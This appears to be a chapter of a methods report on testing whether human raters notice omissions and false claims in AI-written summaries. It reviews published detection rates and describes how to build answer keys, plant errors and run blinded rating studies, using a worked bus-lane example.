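Fox and colleagues collected the published figures they could find on how well people detect omissions. One study in their collection directly compares how often people catch omissions and factual errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (April 2025), Joshua Biro, Jessica Handley and colleagues had physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and almost the same share of the factual errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged.

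These figures also suggest that physicians often edited a draft without fixing the error. If they missed the error about 67% to 75% of the time and left the draft untouched 35% to 45% of the time, then about a fifth to two-fifths of the time they changed something else and still sent the error.

The result may not carry over to summaries. A reply does not condense a document, so physicians have to use their medical knowledge to notice that it omits something the patient needed to hear. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians had no source document to check, which makes them more like readers who know the subject than raters who have the source. They were also deciding whether to send each message rather than trying to list every flaw. That is closer to how people use AI drafts at work, but it probably means they caught fewer errors.

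The study was also too small to show that omissions and factual errors are equally hard to catch. The percentages fit 20 physicians, since 7 and 9 out of 20 are 35% and 45%. If two of the four errors were omissions, they had 40 chances in total to catch each type. With both rates near 30%, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points either way. The physicians' true rates could be 20% for omissions and 40% for factual errors, or the reverse, and the study could still find no difference. The true gap would have to be about 29 points, such as 45% against 16%, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

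More physicians would have reduced that margin, but a bigger problem is that the study tested only four errors. A subtler factual error or a more glaring omission could have changed the result. Even with 400 physicians reviewing the same four drafts, the study would mostly have measured how hard those four errors were to catch. Fox and colleagues suggest that people miss omissions "but not selectively", though they call the comparison indicative. With so few errors, the study is weak evidence even for this tentative claim.

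A better test would delete a fact from one copy of a summary, alter the same fact in another copy and give the copies to different raters. For the bus lane, one copy could omit the overspend and the other could give it as £0.4m instead of £1.4m. Repeating this with dozens of facts would keep any single fact from deciding the result. Distinguishing a 30% detection rate from a 40% one would take about 360 judgments of each version, as in the example of readers asking about costs, and more if each rater judged several summaries.

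### Radiologists, missing words and false alarms

The highest individual detection rate for omissions comes from an easier task. In *Error detection in emergency radiology reports using a large language model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve radiologists on reports with missing words. The radiologists caught 61.8% of these gaps on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. According to Fox and colleagues, a reader could detect the gaps from the report itself. For example, anyone who read "there is a fracture of the left" would know that something was missing without seeing the scan.

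On the same task, one radiologist caught nearly every error and another missed more than half, so the result of a test with only two or three raters could depend on who they are. Differences in who took part could also explain some of the variation between the studies in this section.

Two physicians also differed in how well they detected false statements. They judged texts from MEDEC, the collection on which Fox's team compared its two prompts, without a source to check. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians classified 81% and 69% of the texts correctly. These percentages count both the flawed texts they caught and the sound ones they passed, so they don't show how many errors each physician caught. If half of the texts were flawed, a physician could score 69% by catching 38% of the errors with no false alarms, or by catching every error and wrongly flagging 62% of the sound texts.

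Few studies report false-alarm rates. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checked reports that each contained up to seven planted errors, but they weren't told how many. Two radiologists read each report, including 16 with no planted errors. In the 32 readings of those 16 reports, they logged only three errors, none of which they considered significant, so at most 9% of the readings produced a false alarm. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

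The radiologists logged more errors when more had been planted, so they were not simply reluctant to report them. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading when the team had planted one or two, 2.7 when it had planted three or four, and 4.2 when it had planted five to seven. Some of the logged errors may not have been planted ones, so these averages give only the maximum number of planted errors the radiologists could have caught. For the reports with the most errors, that maximum is between 60% and 84% of those planted. Omissions made up 9% of the logged errors and hallucinations 57%, but these shares depend on how many of each the team planted, so they don't show which were harder to catch.

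The team meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant. A test that counted only errors graded as significant would have scored many of these as misses, even though the radiologists had recorded them.

### Longer reports and political subjects

None of these studies tested raters on summaries of long policy reports, and such summaries may be harder to check. Saunders and colleagues chose longer passages because they expected the model's help to matter more with them, but a rater could still read one in about twelve minutes. OpenAI said evaluating a summary takes about ten minutes. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need two hours and 40 minutes to read a 40,000-word report on a bus lane once, before checking the summary against it. Raters who skim the report will miss some omissions because they never read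 the facts the summary left out.

With longer sources, a detection rate also depends more on how the tester defines an omission. Bedi and colleagues used a language model to label every important source sentence that was missing from the summary. Transcripts of consultations averaged 52 sentences, and the model labelled 11.4% of them, about six per summary. The records behind one hospital's discharge summaries averaged 358.5 sentences, and the model labelled 61%, about 219 per summary. A summary one-tenth as long as the record could hardly have included all of these, and no rater would list them all. A rater who reported the 20 worst omissions would have done a useful job but would score only 9%.

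Politics could affect raters even when they have the report open, because they still have to decide which missing facts matter. A supporter of the bus lane might notice that summary B leaves out the two closed shops, decide that they are a detail and write nothing down. The tester would then count the omission as missed, although the rater had seen it. If clinicians with similar training accept only two-thirds of each other's omissions, councillors who disagree about the lane will probably agree no more often. Asking raters to list everything that is missing before they judge its importance would help testers distinguish facts that raters overlooked from facts they considered unimportant.

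### Published figures for human detection

The rates below are for people working without help from a model, except where the table gives an assisted rate. A dash means evidence is missing.

| Study | Task | Raters | Flaw | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Topic-based summaries, with the passage | Paid contractors | One hidden omission or inaccuracy | 27%; 45% with model critiques | — |
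| Bedi and colleagues | Medical summaries, with the source | Clinicians, 75 reviews | Omissions | 50.4%; 60.3% with highlighting | — |
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies to patients, no source | Physicians, probably 20 | Four planted omissions and factual errors | About 25–33% for each type | — |
| Shen and colleagues | Radiology reports | 12 radiologists | Missing words | 61.8% on average; range 42–92% | — |
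| MEDEC | Medical texts, no source | 2 physicians | One wrong statement | — (accuracy 81% and 69%) | — |
| *RadMatch* | Radiology reports | 4 radiologists | Up to seven errors of several types | — | At most 9% of 32 readings |

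## Deciding which facts a summary had to include

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so before a tester can count omissions, someone has to decide which of the missing facts belonged in the summary. Any detection rate for omissions depends on that decision, and the two clinicians in *OmitEHR* disagreed so often that they would have chosen different facts.

### When leaving something out is an error

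Some people hold that leaving out a true fact is a matter of length and purpose, not an error. Good summaries of the same report can differ a lot. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) give the example of a source with two facts that everyone would mention and four more that most people would. A summary with room for four facts should include the first two and any two of the other four. That allows six equally good summaries, each missing two facts that most people would mention. A tester who counted those omissions as errors would find fault with all six.

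Others hold that leaving out a decisive fact makes a summary inadequate for its user, even if everything in it is true. Reiter gives an example from his student Francesco Moramarco's research. A patient tells the doctor that he feels hot all the time, and the summary of the consultation leaves it out. The next doctor to read the summary could make the wrong diagnosis, whether or not the symptom was left out to save space.

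Most people, Reiter included, would not defend either position in every case. It is harder to agree on how far a length limit justifies leaving a fact out, and looking at what the summary kept helps. Summary B of the bus-lane report uses seven words on ridership and pollution, while "The scheme ran £1.4m over budget" takes six. Anyone who defends B because it had to be short must therefore argue that ridership and pollution mattered more to the councillors than the overspend. Nenkova and colleagues apply the same principle, that an ideal summary includes a less important fact only after it has included all the more important ones.

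Sometimes the essential facts won't fit within the length limit. In that case the person who set the limit is at fault, and the tester should report the resulting omissions separately from the summarizer's mistakes.

### Stating the reader, the purpose and the length

Many disputes about which facts to include disappear once the tester writes down who will read the summary, what they will use it for and how long it may be. For the bus lane, the statement could be "for councillors who will vote on keeping the lane and will not read the report; at most 60 words". Under that statement, a summary can omit the name of the firm that counted the cyclists but must include the overspend. The length limit doesn't justify any of summary B's omissions, because summary A includes all eight facts in 54 words.

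Changing the statement would change the key. A summary for a cycling club's newsletter must include the injury figures but could omit the budget, while the council's finance officer needs the budget first. Even summary B would be acceptable under the title "Benefits of the trial" if the councillors also received a summary of the costs.

One text can also have several purposes. A commenter on Reiter's post points out that many health systems treat an undocumented service as not performed, and that in many countries a gap in the record shifts the burden of proof in a malpractice case. So a note could contain everything the next doctor needs and still be incomplete for the hospital's billing office or its lawyers.

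Without a clear standard, raters rely on general impressions. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well summaries covered the important information in 100 news articles. The workers had the articles but no list of facts to look for. Their agreement was 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The team also collected ratings from workers who saw only the summaries. Across the 12 summarization systems tested, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.93, and both rose with summary length. The workers seem to have given higher ratings to summaries that looked informative, whether or not they had the article to check.

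A statement of purpose doesn't settle every case, such as whether councillors who are told that shop takings fell 9% also need to know that two shops closed. The tester needs an answer key for these cases.

### Using one reference summary

The easiest answer key to get is a summary that a person has already written. The tester counts any fact that appears in this reference summary but not in the AI summary as an omission.

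Zou, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, used this method on pre-ChatGPT models' summaries of chats, emails, meetings and customer-service conversations. Their software found the lines of each conversation that best matched the reference summary, then those that best matched the model's summary. It labelled a line as omitted if the line contained key words that appeared in the reference but not in the model's summary. When several lines had the same missing words, the software kept only the first.

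Three annotators then checked the labels for 1,000 summaries. They accepted 95.4% of them, and their agreement was 0.65 on kappa, a similar scale. Each annotator checked 25 summaries an hour, so the work took 120 hours in total. They could work that fast because they were shown the reference, the matching lines and the proposed labels. They were asked whether the software had compared the two summaries correctly, but not whether the reference contained the right facts.

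The reference summary may not have included every important fact. In one of the conversations, Adam and Karen worry that their friend May is depressed. According to the reference summary, they are worried about her and Karen will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. According to the model's summary, May was depressed and didn't want to see a specialist, and Karen would call a friend. The software flagged the missing words "Adam", "worried" and "psychologist". But the model had included May's refusal to see a specialist, which isn't in the reference and may matter more to anyone trying to help her. If another model had left out the refusal, the software would not have flagged it, because it only checked for facts in the reference.

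The software also made errors because it matched words instead of meanings. In another conversation, the reference says Yuri is devastated by her rabbit's death. The software traced the missing word "devastated" to a line where someone else remembers losing her own rabbit.

By this standard, even the stronger models left something out of at least 70% of their summaries. That figure partly reflects how much two summaries of the same conversation naturally differ.

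References written by experts have the same weakness. In *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization*, Trienes, Youssef and colleagues (2023) had experts compare automatic summaries of chest X-ray reports with the conclusions that radiologists had written. The experts found omissions in up to 52% of the summaries and additions in up to 57%. But the team suspects that some of the radiologists' choices depended on information that wasn't in the reports. In one of the two collections, some reports had identical findings but different conclusions, and some conclusions included statements with no basis in the findings, so no summarizer could have matched those references reliably.

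### Combining several references with the Pyramid method

Nenkova and colleagues deal with the quirks of individual writers by asking several people to summarize the same source. An annotator marks each piece of information in the summaries, counting different wordings of the same fact as one piece. A fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For example, six people summarized articles about an industrial-espionage case. All six mentioned that a manager called López had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that fact has a weight of 6. Three gave the date, March 1993, so it has a weight of 3. Usually a few facts have high weights and many have a weight of 1, hence the name "pyramid".

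To score a new summary, the tester adds up the weights of its facts and divides the total by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts.

Suppose four people summarize a report on a new migraine pill. All four say that it relieves pain, three say that patients take it once a day, and three say that it works within an hour. Six other facts appear in only one summary each, and one of these is that the pill is dangerous when taken with a common blood-pressure drug. If a fact earns one point for each of the four summaries that include it, the highest possible score for a summary with three facts is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

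| Facts in the new summary | Total weight | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief, once a day, warning | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Pain relief, once a day, within an hour | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Pain relief only | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

The summary without the warning gets a perfect score, and the one with the warning gets 0.80. The weights measure how many people chose to mention a fact, not how much harm its absence could do. If all four writers had overlooked the warning, it would not be in the key.

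The last row shows why a tester looking for omissions should avoid the original score. A summary with a single fact can get full marks, because the tester compares it with the best possible summary of the same size. Nenkova and colleagues also define a modified score, which compares every summary with the best possible summary of the references' average size. The four writers in this example mentioned 16 facts, counting repeats, for an average of four each, and the best four facts have a total weight of 11.

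The method takes a lot of work because it needs several writers for every source. To find out how many, Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored pairs of them against one to nine reference summaries. With a single reference, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on who had written the reference. The team treated the results from nine references as correct. By that standard, a single reference gave the wrong result on which summary was better, or whether the two tied, 35% of the time, compared with 10% for five references. The team recommends using four or five.

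Simone Teufel and Hans van Halteren concluded that a stable ranking needs 20 to 30 reference summaries. They counted every change in the ranking, a stricter standard than that of Nenkova and colleagues, who treated scores less than 0.06 apart as ties. In an earlier study, Teufel and van Halteren found that new content was still appearing after 50 people had summarized the same text. A tester therefore can't complete a key just by adding writers, and has to decide where to stop.

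People agree moderately well on how to apply a finished pyramid. In a 2005 evaluation, pairs of untrained volunteers checked 250-word summaries against pyramids of 88 to 171 facts, and their agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 on a version of alpha. Their scores differed by only about 0.06 on average, so their disagreements mostly cancelled out.

### Splitting a reference into atomic facts

Raters find it easier to judge whether one small fact is present than to compare whole summaries. Liu and colleagues therefore split each reference summary into "atomic content units" (ACUs), each containing one fact and just enough context to make sense. "Two shops closed and takings fell 9%" would become two units. Team members wrote all the units, and crowd workers who had passed a test marked each one as present or absent in the AI summaries. A summary's score is the share of units it contains.

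The crowd workers' agreement was 0.75, far above the 0.22 for general ratings of coverage. But the crowd workers only had to judge whether a fact was present, while the general raters also had to decide what was important. In the ACU method, the writer of the reference summary has already made that decision, and nobody measures whether another writer would have made the same one.

The team spent more than 150 hours on about 2,500 short references, or at least three and a half minutes each. Researchers can reuse the units for any number of AI summaries of the same source, so they don't have to repeat this work for each system they compare.

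All units count equally, so the way an annotator splits a sentence affects the score. In the bus-lane report, the shops account for two facts and the overspend for one, although a councillor might care more about the overspend. Longer summaries also have an advantage, and a copy of the whole source would usually score 100%. Liu and colleagues offer a version of the score that penalizes length, but setting a word limit beforehand is simpler.

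A tester might save money by asking a language model to write the references, but the evidence on their quality is mixed. In the 2022 study, crowd workers rated the human references 2.94 out of 5 for coverage on average and GPT-3's summaries 3.76, but those references averaged only 55 words and the workers tended to prefer longer summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references from five other collections with summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model, and found the human summaries more informative. Also, if the model that writes the references tends to overlook the same facts as the model under test, the test won't count those omissions.

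### Listing the facts before anyone sees the summary

For a decision like the councillors' vote, it makes more sense to take the key directly from the source. This needs at least two people who know the subject and understand what the readers have to decide. Each should read the whole source with the statement of purpose beside them, list the facts that the summary must contain, and note where the source gives them. They then compare lists, discuss the differences and record anything they can't agree on.

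The key, the list of facts a summary had to include, should be final before anyone involved reads the AI summary, because the selection of facts in a fluent summary can seem natural. Nenkova and colleagues describe a test for question-answering systems in which assessors built the key largely from the systems' answers. A fact that every system left out could be in that key only if the person who wrote the question had found it separately.

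Before using the list, someone should try to write a summary that includes everything on it within the word limit. If nobody can, the list is too long or the limit is too short. The list that Bedi and colleagues' model produced for one hospital's records would have failed this test because it was far too long for any summary.

The main burden is reading time. If two people each read a 40,000-word report once, they spend more than five hours in total before they discuss any facts. A published checklist can save some of that work if the sources are all of one type, as with the simulated consultations that Anderson's and Kernberg's teams used.

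The weak point is agreement among the people who decide which facts a summary had to include. The clinicians in *OmitEHR* only had to judge candidates that software had flagged, and people who have to list the facts themselves could easily disagree more.

In an older method, raters score every sentence of the source from 0 to 10 for its suitability for a summary, so they don't have to write anything from scratch. The scores work for summaries of any length, but only if the summarizer copies whole sentences, which language models rarely do.

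### Writing questions the summary must answer

A key can also consist of questions, such as "Did the scheme stay within its budget?" A person who has seen only the summary tries to answer them, and the tester checks the answers against the source. This method suits AI summaries well because the summary's wording doesn't matter. It also resembles how readers use summaries.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) uses questions to find out which information experts consider important in research papers. The experts rate each question from 1, if they would exclude the answer from a summary, to 4, if they would definitely include it. They are asked to assume that the paper contains an answer and to ignore the answer's length. Because they don't rate the questions for a particular paper, the same list can work for a whole class of documents. A council could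 write one list for all its trial schemes, with questions about cost, local business, safety and traffic. The list would take about an afternoon to write, and each new report would then need only a set of correct answers.

A general list of questions can't cover unusual events, such as a bridge that cracked during the trial, so someone still has to read each report to look for them.

People may also disagree about what counts as an answer. "The scheme cost more than planned" answers the budget question, but a councillor might vote differently after learning that the overspend was £1.4m. The tester should write down the minimum acceptable answer with each question.

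### How far people agree about what matters

People often disagree when researchers ask them directly which parts of a text are important. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found low agreement when annotators marked the most important entities in a document, such as people, places and organizations. It also notes that few researchers have tried to define which statements, rather than entities, are important.

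Recent studies often measure importance indirectly, by asking people to write summaries and treating whatever appears in them as important. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) argues that it should be hard to summarize a document without mentioning its most important entities, and that people can agree fairly easily on whether a summary mentions one. The choice of summary is still subjective, so the paper recommends using several. *GUM-SAGE* (2025) uses five per document, each a single sentence of at most 380 characters.

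This makes the data more consistent, partly because it removes the difficult judgment. A single sentence has room for who did what to whom, and *GUM-SAGE* asked its writers to put that first. Costs, exceptions and side effects will often be left out, as the warning about the migraine pill nearly was. A key built this way is better for testing whether a summary conveys what a document is about than for finding an omission that could change a decision.

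Clearer instructions probably help graders agree. When Fox and colleagues gave two language models a written rubric for grading importance, the models' agreement rose from a kappa of 0.18 to 0.66. People with different experience may not agree as easily as two models using the same rubric. Two graders can also agree and both be wrong.

### Weighting facts by their consequences

To find omissions that matter, a tester can weight each fact by what would happen if the reader never learned it. For the bus lane, the tester could ask whether a councillor who discovered the fact after voting might want to change their vote. A fact gets 3 points if it could change the vote by itself, 2 if it could do so together with other facts, and 1 if it probably couldn't.

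The weights below are one possible set. Summary C is new and reports only the faster buses, the fall in shop takings and the overspend.

| Fact | Weight | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus journeys 12% faster | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclist injuries down from 8 to 5 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Shop takings down 9% | 3 | No | Yes |
| £1.4m over budget | 3 | No | Yes |
| Two shops closed | 2 | No | No |
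| Side-street traffic up 15% | 2 | No | No |
| Ridership up 6% | 1 | Yes | No |
| Pollution down 4% | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Unweighted completeness** | | 4/8 = 50% | 3/8 = 38% |
| **Weighted completeness** | | 8/18 = 44% | 9/18 = 50% |

B scores higher than C when every fact counts equally, but lower when the facts are weighted. That change depends on judgments that a supporter of the lane might reject. If the supporter gave the shop takings and the overspend 2 points each instead of 3, B would again score higher, with 8/16 (50%) to C's 7/16 (44%).

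A tester can't remove that disagreement with a better formula but can make it visible. A supporter and an opponent should each assign weights to the facts before seeing any summaries. If one summary scores higher under both sets of weights, the ranking doesn't depend on whose weights the tester uses. If the ranking changes, the tester should report both results and say which facts caused the change.

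A weighted score can also hide a serious omission. A summary that left out only the overspend would score 15/18, or 83%, and readers might think it was a good summary. The question-answering tests that Nenkova and colleagues describe deal with this by dividing facts into "vital" ones, which an answer must contain, and acceptable ones, which it can leave out. Assessors can disagree about that division too. For the bus lane, the vital facts could be those that both the supporter and the opponent gave 3 points. A summary that left out any of them would fail, whatever its total score.

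## Running and scoring a rating study

An answer key lists what a summary should contain. To test whether raters notice omissions, the tester also needs summaries with known flaws, and enough sound summaries to measure how often raters report flaws that aren't there.

### Planting the errors

The tester starts with a sound summary, but one written by a person may not be sound. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers often treat as correct. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and the average was 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These figures may be too high, because the audit was strict and a concise note can reasonably leave things out. Still, if a tester deletes one fact from a note that already lacks several, a rater who flags the note may be reacting to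 the other omissions.

For the bus lane, the sound summary could be a neutral version of summary A with all eight facts. Two people should check each sentence against the report, and each fact in the key against the summary. The tester then chooses one fact, such as the overspend, and makes versions that differ only in how they treat that fact.

| Version | Sentence about the budget |
|---|---|
| Sound | The scheme ran £1.4m over budget. |
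| Omission | None |
| False claim | The scheme ran £0.4m over budget. |
| Loaded wording | The scheme ran a trifling £1.4m over budget. |

A deleted fact often survives elsewhere in the text. Fox's team found that 44% of its attempts at complete removal failed. If another sentence mentions cuts "to cover the extra cost", for example, readers can still infer the overspend. The tester can check for this by giving the edited version to someone who has seen neither the report nor the original summary and asking, "Did the scheme stay within its budget?" If that person can answer, the tester has more to delete.

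The edit shouldn't leave other clues either. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) planted false claims in summaries of stories and adjusted the surrounding text to keep each summary internally consistent. Length can also give away an omission, because the flawed version is always a sentence shorter. One remedy is to delete something trivial from some of the sound summaries, such as the name of the firm that counted the cyclists. If raters flag these trivial omissions as often as the missing overspend, they are noticing gaps without judging their importance.

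Slanting a summary by selection takes several deletions. The match for summary B should leave out two favourable and two unfavourable facts, so that the two summaries are equally incomplete. If raters then flag B more often, this is more likely because it is one-sided than because of how much it omits.

The chosen facts should come from every part of the source. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the GPT-4o generation tended to summarize the beginning and end of long inputs more faithfully than the middle. Raters who skim may also neglect the middle.

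Even carefully planted omissions can differ from real ones, because a person deletes the facts that come to mind, while a model leaves facts out for other reasons. The detection rate for planted omissions applies to real summaries only if the planted omissions resemble the real ones. The tester can therefore first use the key to find what real AI summaries of comparable reports leave out, then plant omissions of the same kind.

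### Overall preferences and separate scales

The quickest question to ask raters is which of two summaries they prefer. It suits a council choosing between two products, but raters may prefer a summary because it is better written. Separate scales for completeness, faithfulness and readability let raters judge the prose separately from the content.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI summaries of 1,820 sources: Chinese web novels, research papers, sets of news articles, videos of scientific talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. For each source, three raters hired online saw one human summary and five by different models, in random order, without knowing that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four separate scales and then ranked all six overall.

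The informativeness scale comes closest to measuring completeness. A summary could get a 5 only if it left out nothing "that would change the reader's understanding". Raters scored the human summaries higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. On coherence, they scored the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher than the human ones, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. On conciseness, the scores of four of the five models did not differ reliably from the human summaries' scores.

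The human lead on content barely changed with different prompts and settings. The models might have seen the published human summaries during training, so the team had 81 people write 120 new ones, and the lead grew slightly in all five collections. For research papers, it rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points on informativeness. In another analysis of research papers, with language models as the judges, the lead on informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third. This suggests that AI summaries may leave out more when the source is a long report, though that depends on how well those models judge informativeness.

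Liu and colleagues argue that smooth prose helps explain why earlier studies, which asked for overall preferences, found AI summaries as good as human ones. This is plausible and fits the mismatch between errors and quality scores in Anderson's test of clinical scribes. But Liu's ranking doesn't demonstrate the effect, because raters also ranked the human summaries higher overall. They had just scored each summary for content, which may have kept them focused on it. A better test would ask a second group only to rank the summaries and check whether the human ones ranked lower than they did with the first group.

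A council also can't use the scores to work out how often a model leaves out something vital, because one point off for informativeness might mean a missing overspend or a few missing details. Nobody planted omissions, so we can't calculate how many the raters overlooked. The raters must also have noticed gaps more easily than someone checking a single summary would, because they saw six summaries together and could spot when one lacked something the other five included.

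The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.84, partly because of how the team selected them. Of 787 people who took a qualifying test, the team hired only the 167 whose scores tracked those of experts. It later excluded raters whose scores drifted too far from everyone else's, and calculated agreement among those who remained.

Excluding raters for disagreeing with the others is risky in a test of omissions, because the only rater who notices that a summary left out an overspend will look like an outlier. It would be safer to screen raters with planted errors, where the tester knows the right answer.

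High agreement on rating scales isn't unusual. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), agreement among raters of meeting summaries was 0.81 for completeness and 0.84 for factual accuracy. But three raters would also agree perfectly if they all missed the overspend and gave summary B full marks, so measuring agreement can't replace checking the ratings against known flaws.

### Checking fact by fact

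A checklist replaces one broad judgment with many small ones, but most researchers haven't worked this way. Krishna and colleagues surveyed papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found 44 that used human raters. In 37 of those, the raters judged each summary as a whole.

The team compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. In the first, three raters scored each whole summary for faithfulness. In the second, three raters marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was the share of supported clauses. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread (standard deviation) between raters' scores for the same story summary fell from 18.5 points with whole-summary scoring to 6.8 with clause scoring. Across all the material, it fell from 14.0 to 7.8. Both methods ranked the summarizers in the same order, so the main benefit of the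 clause method was precision.

The drop of nearly 12 points for stories probably overstates that benefit. An average of many yes-or-no judgments varies less than a single score, even when raters disagree about which clauses are wrong. The whole-summary scores for stories also came from an earlier study with different raters. For biomedical articles, where Krishna and colleagues collected both sets of ratings, the spread fell from 11.8 to 7.3.

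Checking a summary clause by clause can't reveal an omission, however, because the missing fact isn't in any of the clauses. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem when six physicians judged answers to patients' questions. Judging sentence by sentence raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. Agreement on whether an answer communicated the risks, which required noticing when a warning was absent, was only 0.24 to 0.43 whether or not the physicians judged sentence by sentence. The team suspects that sentence-level ratings capture missing information poorly. These were medical answers rather than summaries, and the physicians had no list of the warnings each answer needed.

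A checklist for omissions should therefore follow the answer key instead of the summary. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) describes one for meeting minutes, with facts taken from human-written minutes. Annotators considered one fact at a time, marked it as captured if the AI-written minutes stated it or implied it "directly and unambiguously", and wrote a one-line reason. The two annotators agreed on 91% to 92% of items.

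Raw agreement percentages make yes-or-no questions look more reliable than they are. If two people each mark 90% of facts as present without reading anything, they will still agree 82% of the time. The team that coded papers for *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use human evaluation, agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice ones. After a correction for chance, the figures were 0.51 and 0.52. Testers should report a corrected figure next to the raw one.

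A checklist is the best of these formats for grading a summarizer, but it can't show whether people would notice an omission by themselves, because they can see from it which facts to look for. To measure that, the tester should first ask an open question, such as "What important information does this summary leave out or get wrong?", and show the checklist only after the rater has answered. If raters also mark on the checklist how important each missing fact is, the tester can better judge whether a rater who didn't mention an omission overlooked it or thought it didn't matter.

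### One summary at a time, or two

Raters can judge a flawed summary alone or next to a sound version of it. Fox and colleagues define paired discrimination as the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed version below the sound one, with ties counting as half. A judge who can't tell the two apart gets 50%. They treat this figure as an upper limit on how well a judge can detect flaws, because people checking a real summary have no sound version to compare it with.

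Omissions are especially easy to spot when human raters see both versions at once. Someone who reads "£1.4m over budget" in one summary and nothing about the budget in the other can spot the omission without opening the report. Side-by-side comparison is still a good way to check the planted omissions, because if people who see both versions don't prefer the complete one, the missing fact was probably too trivial to test.

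A study that measures the detection rate should show each rater only one version of a summary. In their experiment at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues first tried having raters compare summaries, but found that task harder to work with and switched to asking for flaws in single summaries.

The tester can keep the benefits of matched versions by giving them to different people. With 40 summaries like the bus-lane one, each in four versions, four groups of raters could each see 10 sound summaries, 10 with omissions, 10 with false claims and 10 with loaded wording. The versions rotate across the groups, so every version gets judged but nobody sees two versions of the same summary. Because three-quarters of the summaries each rater sees are flawed, raters may come to expect flaws, so it makes sense to add some unrelated sound summaries.

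### Instructions and time

Raters need the same statement of the summaries' intended reader, purpose and length that the key's writers used. They should also know that some summaries are sound, or they may feel obliged to find fault with each one.

Vague complaints are hard to score. When Saunders and colleagues collected critiques to train their model, they asked for one problem per comment and ruled out remarks such as "This answer could be better". In one variant, raters who reported an omission had to highlight the passage the summary should have covered. Under that rule, a rater who wrote only "seems one-sided" would not get credit for noticing the overspend, and scorers could quickly check what each rater meant.

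Raters should read the whole source first. Nearly all the raters Krishna and colleagues questioned said they needed to, even though software had highlighted the passages that seemed to match each clause of the summary. The team tested these highlights on 50 story summaries with a planted false claim and 50 with no planted claim. Raters were right 92% of the time with highlights and 93% without them. The highlights also slowed raters slightly, from 41 to 48 seconds per clause. They saved time only at the start, before raters knew the story.

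That 93% is also a rare measurement of how well people catch false claims with the source open. If half the clauses were false, as the design suggests, raters caught at least 86% of the false ones. The planted errors were simple, such as a wrong name or an added "not", and raters had to give a verdict on every clause. A checklist of the summary's own clauses seems to work well for catching false claims.

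In the CARE study, by contrast, highlighting helped clinicians find more omissions because it marked the possible omissions themselves. Krishna's highlights only helped raters find a passage they could also find by searching for a word.

The right time limit depends on what the tester wants to know. Unlimited time shows how well raters can do, but if a council officer will have 20 minutes to check each summary, a 20-minute limit gives a more realistic result. The tester should record the time spent either way, because a team that finds twice as many omissions but takes four times as long may not be the better choice.

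Fine-grained judgments are slow. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* needed about four minutes to judge a whole answer and nearly eight to judge six of its sentences separately. Bologna and colleagues found that three sentences gave much the same ratings as six, and Krishna's team got similar rankings from half the clauses. But sampling is risky when testing for omissions. If a summary leaves out only the overspend and raters check a random half of the key, there is a 50% chance that they won't check for the overspend.

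### Blinding and the number of raters

Raters who know which product wrote a summary may judge the product's reputation instead of the summary. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries that combine text and tables, annotators did not see the names of the methods, the reference summaries or the automatic scores. Each annotator worked through the tasks in a different order, so fatigue didn't always affect the same items. The team calculated agreement from the original ratings because people agree more after they discuss them.

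When a study uses planted errors, someone also has to decide whether a rater's comment matches the recorded flaw. Unlike in the OpenAI experiment, the judges should be two people who didn't help write the flawed summary and don't know which group of raters the comment came from.

Testers often add items to catch careless raters. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) describes a comparison in which 10% of the tasks were hidden checks with an obvious difference in quality, and Liu's team repeated 5% of its items to see whether raters scored them consistently. A rater can pass all of these checks and still miss an omission in a summary.

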